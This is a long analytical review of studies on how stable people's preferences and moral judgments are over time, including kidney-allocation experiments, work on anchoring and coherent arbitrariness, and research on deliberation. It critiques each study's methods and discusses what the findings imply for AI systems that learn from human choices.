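Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies with up to ten sessions each. In every session, participants decided which patient in each of 60 pairs should get the only available kidney. Study One had 30 participants, and its patients differed in the years of life they would gain, dependent children, drinking and past crimes. Study Two had 82 participants, and its patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, three designed to be easy and three to divide people. The analysis covers the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who answered at least half of the questions.

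In Study Two, participants departed from their usual answer 0.4% to 1% of the time on the easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial pairs. In Study One, only one of the three pairs meant to divide people did, and participants departed from their usual answer to it 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a wider range for controversial pairs, about 10% to 18%. Individual participants' stability on the controversial pairs in Study Two ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants always gave the same answer on each of the six pairs.

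Comparing a person's answers in two interviews would make her look less consistent than comparing each answer with her usual one. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, would give different answers in the two interviews 24% of the time.

People change their answers to other moral questions too. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) studied dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8% to 20% of participants in that study switched between saying someone should make the sacrifice and saying they should not.

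Participants in Study Two saw each repeated pair twice per session, so the researchers could have separated momentary wavering from change over days. If people contradict themselves as often within twenty minutes as they do across two weeks, very little of the instability is lasting change. However, the researchers counted all presentations of a pair together, so their stability scores do not distinguish the two. The later study by Keswani and colleagues has the same design and limitation, but its data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison. After each choice in Study Two, a window asked participants to confirm it, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs, which suggests that few of the changes were slips they noticed at once.

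Boerstler and colleagues also compared the decision rules they had fitted to people's choices. In Study Two, logistic models fitted to two sessions from the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 78%. This small gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each within-person model used a single session while each between-person model used all of a participant's sessions. Models fitted to less data contain more error, which lowers the within-person figure more.

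### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues planned five sessions, held about two days apart on average, but only 132 of their 1,410 recruits gave valid answers in all five. Their results come from the 404 people with at least three valid sessions, so they may understate instability among all the recruits.

The patients in this study differed in up to eight features. In the simplest repeated pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, and the hardest pairs had four on each side. Participants gave something other than their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Their answers were also less stable if they used more features to decide and, to a modest extent, if they took longer.

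To measure how many features a person used, the researchers calculated the entropy of the fitted rule:

entropy = −Σ s_k × ln(s_k)

Here s_k is feature k's share of the total importance of all features. A person who looks only at life years gained has an entropy of 0, and one who gives all eight features equal importance has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. Doubling the number of equally important features adds 0.69 to the entropy, which was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in response stability in the regression.

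Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median, once by the stability of their answers and once by the stability of their rules.

| Answers | Decision rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with the simplest rules and relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more complex rules, which also became simpler |
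| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their relative importance a great deal |

The median split classed about half the sample as unstable on each measure, however steady people were overall. Another drawback is that the measure of stable rules adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so a person with three sessions contributes two terms and a person with five contributes four. The paper describes no correction for this, and without one, people who missed sessions would tend to be classed as having unstable rules. Attendance is unlikely to explain the whole division, though, since the stability of rules correlated strongly with the stability of answers, at 0.65.

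Importance also appeared to change a lot among the 153 people, and the correlation between session number and the amount of change was 0.74. But the researchers measured change as a running total, which can only go up. The total would rise even for a person who always followed the same rule, because the fitted importances contain some error in every session. It also doesn't show whether someone moved steadily towards a new rule or went back and forth.

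These differences matter for AI systems that learn from people's choices. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on 80% of each participant's answers and tested them on the rest. For one common type of model, the error rate was 0.16 higher among people with unstable answers and rules than among those with stable ones. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because when a person gives two different answers to the same pair, a model that makes one prediction for that pair must get one of them wrong. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together made more errors in all four groups, and its error rate was 0.05 higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one.

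### Close calls

Two pairs of patients from Study Two suggest that people don't waver because they have too many differences to keep in mind. In both pairs the patients differed in all five features, but participants gave their usual answer 99% of the time for the first pair and 86% of the time for the second. In the first pair, patient A would gain 20 years of life and patient B only 5, and A also had more dependents, a longer wait and a healthier weight. Only B's longer working hours favoured B. In the second pair, A would gain 25 years and B 20, and A had one more dependent and a healthier weight, but B had waited two years longer and could work 20 hours more a week.

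What distinguishes the second pair is that the reasons are more evenly balanced. Both studies express this with a model that gives each patient a score, which is a weighted sum of the patient's features. If d is A's score minus B's, then

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If A and B have equal scores, the person chooses A half the time. If A scores 1.9 higher, the person chooses it 87% of the time, which matches the average stability on the controversial pairs in Study Two. If A scores 5 higher, the figure is 99.3%, which matches the average on the easy pairs. Boerstler and colleagues found that, on the controversial pairs, people with a larger gap between the scores gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

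That correlation is partly circular, because the researchers fitted each person's weights to all of their answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Inconsistent answers to a pair would narrow the gap between its scores. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights only to pairs that were not repeated, but they do not mention putting everyone's weights on the same scale, which the earlier study did. Without that step, someone who answers erratically gets weights close to zero, which makes every pair look like a close call for that person. The contrast between easy and hard pairs does not depend on fitted weights, and it is large in both studies.

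A changed answer on a close call is weak evidence against a considered preference, since people who have weighed their options carefully can still switch when the reasons nearly balance. To check whether Ruth's choice is this close, an interviewer could ask which job she would take if A paid slightly more. If the jobs were nearly equal to her, the higher salary should lead her to choose A. If she still wavers, she may not have worked out how much salary she would give up for more independence, or she may be unable to compare the two.

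The near equality of two options does not by itself explain why an answer changes, because someone who always chose the better option, however small the margin, would give the same answer every time. Something else must also influence the choice, and it can change the answer more easily when the margin is small.

### Careless answers

Carelessness probably explains little of the change on controversial pairs, because it would also affect easy ones. If participants answered at random on a share c of all presentations, they would depart from their usual answer about c/2 of the time on any pair. On the easy pairs in Study Two, they did so at most 1% of the time, so c is at most about 2%. Purely random answers would therefore explain at most about one of the 12 to 14 percentage points on the controversial pairs.

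Response times give little sign that people change their answers through carelessness. When Boerstler and colleagues looked only at answers that took at least nine seconds, average stability was 92%, compared with 93% for all answers. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair), whereas someone clicking through the questions would be faster.

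Skimming is harder to rule out. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the features, anyone who read only the first two lines would have judged the same pair on different features each time. This could change the answer on a controversial pair, but it would rarely matter on an easy one, where most features favour the same patient. The researchers dropped every session in which a participant failed an attention check, so ordinary surveys probably contain more careless answers than these data do.

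A slip is weak evidence about whether someone has a considered preference. If Ruth clicks on the wrong job by mistake, she may still have a considered preference for the other one. Skimming is a worse sign, because her answer then rests on only some of the facts, even if she gives the same answer again.

### Different considerations each time

An attentive person may also think of different things on different days. Koriat (2012), in *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, uses this to explain both why people change their answers and how confident they are in them. In his self-consistency model, a person choosing between two options draws a small sample of the considerations, images and associations in her memory, each of which favours one option. In the version he simulated, she stops as soon as three in a row favour the same option. If that has not happened after seven, she goes with the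 majority.

Suppose 70% of what Ruth could recall about the two jobs favours B. Across all possible sequences, she will choose B 86% of the time. If 90% favours B, she will choose it 99.6% of the time. These figures are close to the average stability on the controversial and easy pairs in Study Two. The match shows that an ordinary process could produce both results, but it doesn't test the model, since Koriat chose the limits of three and seven for his own simulation. The model would also explain why unusual answers take longer, because mixed considerations require more draws before three in a row agree.

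According to the model, a person is confident when most of the considerations she sampled favoured her choice, so her confidence should predict whether she will choose the same way again. Koriat tested this on 41 students, who answered 60 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat. They answered each question five times, across two days one week apart, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, they repeated their first choice 97% of the time. When students gave one answer four times and the other once, their confidence averaged 69 for the frequent answer and 41 for the other.

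Repeating a choice might itself make people more confident, and average confidence did rise slightly, from 81 in the first round to 84 in the fifth. Koriat therefore looked at confidence in the first round alone. It averaged 82 for choices students repeated at least twice in the next four rounds, and 51 for choices they repeated once or not at all. This comparison uses only the 17 students who made choices of both kinds, but it indicates that people have some sense of how firm an answer is before anyone asks them again.

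This sort of instability suggests that a particular answer is not a considered preference. Someone who bases a decision on the first three things that come to mind has not weighed the relevant reasons. But Koriat distinguishes between what is available in memory, which changes little, and what comes to mind on one occasion. Ruth may have formed her considerations over years of thinking about work, and the answer she gives most often may be the one she would reach if she went through all of them.

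There are two reasons for caution about that. The simulated version counts considerations without weighing them, though one serious objection to a job can outweigh six small attractions. In the model, confidence also depends on how far the considerations agree, not on how good they are. If a friend kept bringing up poor arguments for B, Ruth would have more arguments for B to recall, and her answers would become steadier and more confident.

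How a question is asked can also affect what comes to mind. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) shows experimentally that people's moral judgments can reverse completely from one task to another, as preferences between bets do. Both kidney studies always asked participants to choose between two patients, so their figures leave out any instability that a different task would have revealed.

### Leaving it to chance

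Some people vary their answers on purpose. In a 2017 paper, *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva described an experiment in which people chose between lotteries. The participants knew that some questions would be repeated several times in a row, yet a large majority gave different answers to the same question at least once, mostly when neither lottery was clearly better. Neither forgetting nor new information can explain this. People who are unsure which option is better may prefer to spread their choices rather than risk being wrong every time.

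In the kidney studies, a participant might believe that two patients with equally strong claims should have an equal chance. The researchers offered no coin toss, so she could act on that belief only by picking a patient at random. She could do this without noticing that she had seen the pair before.

Someone choosing between two patients may prefer, after weighing the reasons, to leave the choice to chance. Her answers may then change from one session to the next, but this does not count against her preference being a considered one. How often she picks each patient should stay the same across sessions. Researchers could test this by adding a coin toss as a third option, which someone who randomizes on purpose should choose repeatedly. They would still need to ask why she chose it, since tossing a coin is also a way to avoid thinking about a hard case.

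### Changing one's mind

A real change of mind should produce a single switch, from a run of one answer to a run of the other. Ten answers split evenly between A and B but given in random order would contain five switches on average.

If people's decision rules really change, sessions that are further apart should agree less. Keswani and colleagues found only a weak tendency of this kind, with a correlation of −0.12 between the stability of the fitted rules and the time between sessions. (The paper's text describes the correlation as positive, but the coefficient and the graph's caption are negative.) Time therefore accounts for very little of the disagreement between sessions. The study lasted less than two weeks, so it cannot exclude slower changes.

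The evidence of change is better for the 153 people with unstable answers and rules. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on the later ones. For three of the four training sessions, the model's error rate for this group rose with the number of choices made since training. Steady noise would make the error rate high from the start but would not make it rise. Growing carelessness could make it rise, so the increase does not prove that these people changed their views.

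If Ruth weighs the same facts again, with the same tastes, and reaches a different answer, her earlier preference was by definition not a considered one. Her new preference may be considered, particularly if she changed her answer because she noticed a reason she had missed. In that case, a researcher who treated the change as noise would be ignoring the better answer.

### When a rule grows simpler

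Keswani and colleagues are unsure why some people's rules became simpler while their answers stayed stable. One possible reason is mental fatigue. Someone tired of comparing eight features may look only at the one that matters most to her, and her earlier choices would then be the better guide to what she thinks. The other possible reason is that people were still forming their preferences. They may start with complicated rules and drop the features that turn out not to matter to them, in which case the later choices are the better guide. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that studies also need to collect people's reasons.

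It is also possible that no one dropped any features. If someone answered every question with a coin flip, the fitted importances would all be small and similar, and because entropy depends only on their shares of the total, the rule would appear to use almost every feature. As people get used to the task and answer less erratically, entropy can fall even if they consider the same features as before. For the same reason, the high entropy of people with unstable answers does not show that they deliberated over many features. Those whose rules were also unstable answered faster than those with stable rules.

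Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced their choices. According to Keswani and colleagues, the ratings matched the choices least well among people with stable answers, probably because these people rated more features as important than they actually used. If they had concluded that one or two features should decide the matter, they would probably have rated only those as important. This slightly favours fatigue as the explanation, but the difference between the groups was only just significant, and there was no significant difference when people ranked the features instead.

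The timing of the simplification could be a better test. A session took about 22 minutes, and participants usually had two days before the next. If people simplify their rules during a session and return to more complex ones at the start of the next, fatigue is the likely cause. If they keep the simpler rule in the next session, they have probably settled on it, unless they are bored with the whole study. Sixty choices are too few to fit reliable rules to both halves of one person's session, so researchers would have to look for the pattern across many people.

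A participant's answers can become more stable because she has decided that only life years gained should count, or because she has stopped reading the other seven lines. In both cases, she looks only at life years gained and will choose the same patient nearly every time she sees a pair again.

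## How experience and deliberation settle a preference

A person's preference can settle in several ways. She may choose often enough to work out how much of one thing she would give up for another, live with a choice and find out whether she likes it, or weigh the reasons until one side is clearly stronger. Studies of each have found more stable answers, at least some of the time. It is less clear whether participants learned what they want or only got used to answering.

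### Practice on easy and hard choices

Hoeffler and Ariely wanted to study people who had no preferences yet, so they used unpleasant noises. Each noise had a loudness and a length, and it earned the listener points that counted towards their pay. The 84 students in the first experiment began with 20 rounds of one of four kinds of experience:

- reading descriptions of the noises
- reading the descriptions and hearing the noises
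- choosing between two noises that were equally loud and long, where one earned fewer points
- choosing between two noises with a real trade-off, such as more points for a louder noise

Students in both choosing groups heard the noise they picked. Everyone then chose one noise from each of the 45 pairs of ten new noises, and finally divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each.

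Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student chose a noise that she later rated below the alternative. Among students who started by reading about and hearing the noises, the violation rate fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. Violations fell significantly in every group except the one that had practised on hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilize preferences fastest, and that this group therefore had less left to learn. The evidence for this is thin, because the groups had only about 21 students each and did not differ significantly in their total number of violations.

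The results on certainty are clearer. Students who had practised on easy choices were significantly surer of their later choices than students who had practised on hard ones, although they were no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that the students who had practised on easy choices mistook the ease of the task for knowledge of their own tastes. Confidence did predict which choices people would repeat in Koriat's study. But he compared answers from the same person, while this experiment compared people who had practised on different choices. If Ruth had practised on pairs of jobs in which one was plainly better, she might feel sure of her taste in jobs without having learned how much salary she would give up for independence.

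Making a choice may also add certainty by itself. In another of their experiments, 182 students either chose between two products or only read about them, then gave a range of acceptable weights for each attribute. Those who had chosen gave slightly narrower ranges, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.055). A narrow range also shows confidence rather than consistency, and the noise experiment found that the two can differ.

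The last experiment tested the effect of practice when choices had no outcome. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens they would never receive, and then rated all six ovens in the study. They chose faster as they went on, and the share of choices that contradicted their ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random picks would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students began close to chance, and even with practice they still contradicted their ratings about half the time.

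Even this modest fall could reflect aimless drift in the students' tastes during the session, rather than settling. The ratings came last, so if tastes were drifting, later choices would match them better than earlier ones because they were closer in time. Collecting ratings at the start as well would help distinguish drift from settling. Under drift, agreement with the first ratings should fall about as fast as agreement with the last ones rises. Retesting people after a delay would also help, since each of these experiments took place in one session.

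### A survey repeated after two weeks

In *Constructed preference stability*, Brouwer (2012) surveyed Dutch households by post about protecting marine life in the North Sea, a good that most people have never had to price. The survey asked whether the household would pay a stated amount, between €5 and €250 a year for ten years. One group answered a single question, and another also answered a follow-up with a second amount. Two weeks later, interviewers asked some of the respondents the same questions again by telephone.

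In the group asked one question, average willingness to pay fell by 12.7%, from about €187 to €163. In the group asked two, the average fell by 3.2% based on the first question and by 1.6% based on both. Brouwer concludes that the extra question gave people experience in choosing and so made their values more stable.

None of these changes was statistically significant, and Brouwer's conclusion depends on the difference between them, which is even less certain. On the first question, the average fell by about €24 in one group and €5 in the other, but his test statistics imply a standard error of nearly €50 for that €19 difference. He seems to have treated the two rounds as separate samples, so comparing each person's two answers would be more precise, but it would have to be far more precise to support his conclusion. Averages can also stay the same while many individuals' answers change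 in opposite directions.

Memory could account for much of the stability too. Only 10% of the people asked about two amounts said they had forgotten their answer to the first, and 13% their answer to the second. Almost 40% had forgotten the highest sum they would pay, which they had named themselves. The people Brouwer reached again were also unusual. Of 7,000 households, 17% returned the survey, and 30% of those gave a telephone number. Among those who returned it, 42% belonged or donated to an environmental organization, so many may have had firm views before the survey arrived.

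One result points to entrenchment: the first amount a household saw strongly predicted the highest sum it said it would pay.

### Discovering a preference or learning a solution

Brouwer set out to test a version of the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which the economist Charles Plott put forward in 1996. On this view, people already have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. Plott described three stages. In the first, people respond to an unfamiliar task impulsively and somewhat randomly. In the second, after practice and feedback and with something at stake, their choices become steadier and reflect what they want. In the third, they also take into account that other people are choosing sensibly. The hypothesis implies that Ruth already has a rate at which she would trade salary for independence, and that enough experience of such trades would reveal it.

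According to the hypothesis, practice makes people consistent, and the preference they end up with was there before they practised. Consistency alone therefore cannot confirm the hypothesis. Brouwer cites a 2008 study by Ian Bateman and colleagues as support, because answers to a series of valuation questions became more orderly. But answers would also become more orderly if people had invented a rule on the first question and learned to apply it.

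A better test would randomly assign people to different starting points and then give them all the same practice. If everyone has a preference to discover, the groups should end up with the same mix of preferences. Suppose half of a large sample hears about small firms first and half about large firms, and after 30 practice choices nearly everyone answers consistently. If 70% of one half and 50% of the other now prefer the small firm, the order of presentation has determined the settled preference of at least one person in five. Those people would pass a retest even though they had no preference to discover.

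Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that people had not practised enough, so it can be refuted only if they state in advance how much practice should be enough. It would also count against the hypothesis if people with plenty of practice, real stakes and clear feedback kept choosing erratically between options that were far from equal, or if a preference they had settled in one setting disappeared in another.

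*Choice Construction versus Preference Construction* (2008), by On Amir and Jonathan Levav, tested the last possibility using decoys. A decoy is worse than one of the alternatives in at least one respect and better in none, but it still beats the other alternative in some respect. If Ruth had a third offer with the same commute and independence as B but a lower salary, B would look better by comparison, although the third offer gives her no information about whether B is better than A. Amir and Levav found that people who repeatedly chose from sets with a decoy could become consistent in those sets without carrying the same preference over when the context changed. They had learned how to choose from one kind of set, but not how much they valued the attributes. What people learned from practising on plain trade-offs carried over better to new contexts.

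The same distinction helps explain the easy choices in the noise experiment. Repetition helps people learn a preference only if they have to use it to choose. A student could get every easy choice right by taking the noise with more points, without asking how much loudness she would put up with for the money.

### Hearing the other side for a weekend

People get little practice at most of the decisions they discuss at length. Ruth will not try out 45 pairs of jobs, so she has to rely on reasons. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the effects of weighing reasons last. The study followed 523 American voters who spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. The voters read balanced briefing materials, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and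 questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same surveys but did not attend.

Participants rated policy proposals from 0 to 10. Fishkin and colleagues averaged the ratings of the 26 most polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average scores changed as follows.

| Issue | Change over the weekend | Change still present after ten months |
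|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| All 26 proposals | −0.27 | −0.09 |

Almost all of a small change in views on health care lasted, but most of the larger changes faded. Once Fishkin and colleagues accounted for changes in the control group over the same ten months, there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy views.

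A retest after ten months would therefore suggest that the participants' views at the end of the weekend were not considered ones, although they had just spent days weighing facts and reasons. Fishkin and colleagues point out that memories fade and that the participants went home to their usual media and a bitter election campaign. The later survey did not ask participants to weigh the reasons again, so it could not show whether their views would have survived doing so. To find out, researchers would have to bring the same people back, give them the briefing materials again and see whether their views returned to what they had been on the Sunday afternoon.

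Voting intentions, however, differed between the groups just before the election, a year after the weekend. Among the participants, 60% planned to vote for Joe Biden and 31% for Donald Trump, compared with 45% and 41% in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". The participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing and knew more about who controlled Congress.

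These differences may partly reflect who agreed to come. The organizers recruited both groups from the same national panel, but from the start the control group had 11 percentage points more people with no education beyond high school, 9 points more homeowners and 8 points more white people. Its average policy score was 0.33 points more conservative, which is more than the participants moved over the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues adjust for these characteristics and still find more support for Biden than predicted, mainly among participants with moderate views and no college degree. But such adjustments can't cover every difference between people who would spend a weekend talking about politics and people who wouldn't.

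The measured changes in the participants also explain little of the unadjusted 15-point gap in Biden voting between the groups. The most important of these changes, the shift in policy views over the weekend, raised the probability of a Biden vote by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for the short-term shift itself is stronger, because the control group's views hardly changed during the same period. There is therefore good evidence that deliberation had an effect that faded, but the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

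### People who planned ahead

Doctors who rely on advance directives need to know whether weighing reasons makes a preference last. An advance directive records what treatment someone would want if she could no longer decide for herself, and it is of little use if she would have changed her mind by then. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about end-of-life treatment more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of the preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among people who had engaged in advance care planning.

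Planning could have produced that difference by making people think through what they would accept. But the comparison was not randomized. People who already know what they want have more reason to write it down, and those who find the question bewildering may put it off. Auriemma and colleagues also found more stable preferences among people with more education, who may be more likely to plan. And someone who has signed a document and told her family about it may repeat its contents because she remembers signing it. Randomly assigning people to a planning conversation would address the first two explanations, but not the last.

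*The stability of treatment preferences* notes that the evidence also rests mainly on imagined situations. NEJM summarizes a study in which researchers asked 818 physicians, with an average age of 69, what they would want if irreversible brain damage left them unable to speak understandably or recognize anyone, then asked again three years later. These physicians had probably seen patients in a similar state, which is about as close as anyone can come to experiencing this outcome before choosing. Someone without that experience could give the same answer for years because nothing had tested her idea of the condition.

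### Showing people their own contradictions

Economists have recently tried a more direct way to find out which answers people stand by. They look for choices that conflict, point out the conflict and let the person decide what to do about it. Suppose Ruth prefers job B to job A, A to a third job C, and C to B. If she wants to rank the jobs, she has to change at least one of these answers, and an interviewer learns more from which one she gives up than from hearing her repeat all three.

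In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke a rule they had picked could change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict in place. Many wanted to follow the standard rules of rational choice and changed their choices to fit them. Participants mostly turned down the rules on offer that contradicted the standard ones, so they were not simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters suggested.

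In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used a similar method with Cornell students who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. After the students reconsidered, their choices were on average more consistent with almost all of the standard rules. The exception involved regret, which suggests the students did not revise their choices on every point where an economist might call them inconsistent.

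Because the experimenters raise the conflicts, these results depend less on who chooses to deliberate than the comparison between people with and without advance directives does. The risk is social pressure. Someone who has just seen that her answers clash may change one to look sensible, and the wish to be consistent is a cause of entrenchment. Her reasons for changing one answer and keeping the other would help show whether she had learned something. In a plain retest, every revision would count as instability, including those that corrected a mistake.

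### When thinking makes answers less consistent

Some experiments suggest that deliberation makes preferences less stable. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) had people rate a set of objects twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 32 students to rate the attractiveness of Chinese characters from −25 to 25, either by thinking hard about their reasons or by following their first impression. The students who thought about their reasons changed their ratings by an average of 7.9 points, and the others by 5.8.

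Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found similar differences for paintings and for the taste of jellybeans. In the jellybean experiment, ratings from a group given no instructions were about as consistent as those based on first impressions, which suggests that deliberation reduced consistency and that relying on intuition did not increase it. With descriptions of apartments, deliberation reduced consistency when there were nine attributes (ratings changed by an average of 6.6 points with deliberation and 5.2 without it) but made no significant difference when there were three.

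Nordgren and Dijksterhuis explain this by comparing deliberation to a spotlight, which picks out a few features at a time and gives them too much weight. If it picks out different features each time, the ratings will change. This fits Koriat's account, in which people sample a few considerations at a time. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also describe an earlier experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, in which people who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than people who had not.

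The deliberation in these experiments was very brief, however. Students told to think hard about a Chinese character spent an average of 4.6 seconds on it, compared with 2.4 seconds for those who went by first impressions. For the apartments, the difference was less than a second. Such brief thought may be enough to find a reason that sounds good, but it is too brief to compare that reason with others. Few people have reasons for liking a flavour or the shape of a character, so the results also may not apply to a choice between jobs.

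The statistical evidence is also fragile. The five main tests of consistency gave p-values between 0.028 and 0.05. If the experiments had been large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, about 59% of the tests should have given a p-value below 0.01, and none did. A person who uses only the middle of the rating scale will also show small changes in her ratings, even if she ranks the objects quite differently the second time. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis report no correction for this.

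The finding on consistency does not seem to have been directly replicated. Many studies have tried to replicate a related claim by Dijksterhuis, that people make better complex decisions after being distracted than after thinking consciously. According to *On making the right choice*, these attempts were split almost evenly between successes and failures, and its own large replication found no advantage for distraction. The three studies in *Methodological pitfalls of the Unconscious Thought paradigm* (Waroquier, Marchiori and colleagues, 2009) also found no advantage, and they found some evidence that conscious deliberation led to better decisions. These studies measured the quality of choices, not whether people repeated them, so they weaken the theory behind the consistency finding but do not refute the finding.

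Even if the result holds up, it may not count against deliberation. In the last of the five experiments, students who judged the characters only by their symmetry were the most consistent, and students who considered five attributes were the least. Anyone can be consistent by ignoring everything except symmetry. Someone who has begun to consider more attributes may waver until she works out how much each one matters to her. If she were retested before then, she would seem less consistent than someone who had never considered them.

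### Signs that someone has learned something

Practice can make people consistent without teaching them what they want, and careful thought can make them less consistent for a time. An interviewer therefore cannot tell whether Ruth has learned something just because she repeats her answer. The most useful sign is whether her preference carries over to new cases. If she has worked out that being her own boss is worth €4,000 a year to her, she should be able to use that figure to choose between two firms she has never heard of, and her choice should agree with the salary she names when the interviewer asks what would make the two jobs equally attractive. If she has only become used to saying B, that habit will not help her judge new offers.

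Ruth's answers should also change when the facts behind her reasons change. If she chose B for its independence, news that the small firm is about to introduce strict supervision should make B much less attractive to her. If she still chooses B and finds another reason for it on the spot, independence was probably not the basis of her preference. The order in which an interviewer describes the jobs should not affect her answer.

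Experiencing the outcome allows a stricter check, because people can be wrong about what they will like. Ruth could predict how she would feel after a trial day at each firm, then compare the prediction with how she actually felt. If her predictions improved over several days, that would show she had learned about her own tastes, which repeated choices between descriptions cannot show. She should also become sure about the comparisons she would repeat and doubtful about the rest, unlike the students who became sure of themselves by making easy choices.

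Knowledge is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of a considered preference. At the end of the weekend, the voters in Dallas were no better than before at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate, but ten months later they had improved. They had evidently learned about politics on their own. This does not show that they remembered any argument about immigration, or that they held their views because of one. To find that out, an interviewer would have to ask them for the best case against their position and their reply to it, then see whether their view changed when the reply failed.

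## How arbitrary starting points and past choices become lasting preferences

If Ruth values independence at €4,000 a year and uses that figure to compare pairs of jobs, her answers will be consistent whether she worked the figure out or picked it up by accident. In several experiments, a random number raised or lowered all the amounts people were willing to pay, and in one, part of the effect remained two months later. Making a choice can also change what people want, as can mistakenly believing they made it.

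### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay for it. They had a reason to answer truthfully, because a random procedure could turn either answer into a real purchase.

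Students with the lowest fifth of numbers offered $16 for the keyboard on average, and those with the highest fifth offered $56. For every product, the top fifth offered at least twice as much as the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better-rated wine above the other. Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*, meaning that a person's valuations are consistent with one another, but their general level depends on something irrelevant.

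Students with the highest numbers offered $26 for the trackball, more than students with the lowest numbers offered for the keyboard, although nearly everyone preferred the keyboard. Only a comparison between students with different starting numbers reveals this problem.

The students may not have known what a keyboard costs, so Ariely and colleagues also tested a high-pitched scream, which has no market price and which people could hear beforehand. They played it to 132 people for 30 seconds. They then asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked another the same about 50 cents, and asked a third no such question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the sound, nine times in all. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 40, and the third group for 44. All three groups wanted more for longer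 sounds, in about the same proportions.

The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds. In Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, practice made people's choices between noises more consistent, but here it did not remove the influence of the first price. Practice was limited, though, because people who asked for too much money heard no sound in that round. On average, participants listened again only 2.8 to 4.5 times.

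### How one decision fixes the next

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by *imprinting*, in which a first decision fixes a value that later decisions follow. In their example, a shopper has no exact value for a bottle of wine, only a range of acceptable prices, which is $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. Someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle. She would easily refuse at $40 and accept at $3, but $25 lies inside her range, so her existing preferences don't settle the answer. She has to choose, says yes, and then treats that answer as a precedent. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, so her range narrows to between $25 and $30 for the average wine and between $25 and $50 for the rare one.

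Ariely and colleagues don't specify how the buyer makes her first choice. In the simplest case, she accepts or rejects the first price at random, and later settles at random on a value in the part of her $5 to $30 range that fits that answer. If the first price is $10, her value falls between $10 and $30 half the time and between $5 and $10 the other half, for an average of $13.75. If the first price is $25, the average is $21.25. The random price shifts her average valuation even though she never takes it as advice.

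The first answers in one of their experiments looked close to random. They asked 44 students whether they would listen to an unpleasant sound again for 10 cents or for 90 cents. 55% agreed for 10 cents and 73% for 90 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the third such question, the figures were 41% and 82%, so by then the students had formed a value to compare the offers with.

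That value depended on which offer came first. One group received offers of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other received them in reverse, each time with a different sound. For the first sound, the groups asked for 34 and 73 cents respectively. By the third, both groups had seen all three amounts. The group that started at 10 cents had just seen 90, which favoured a higher price, but it still asked for less than the other group, 45 cents against 63. If the students had taken the amounts as hints about a fair price, the order should not have mattered. The later amounts still had some effect, since the gap between the groups fell from 39 cents to 18.

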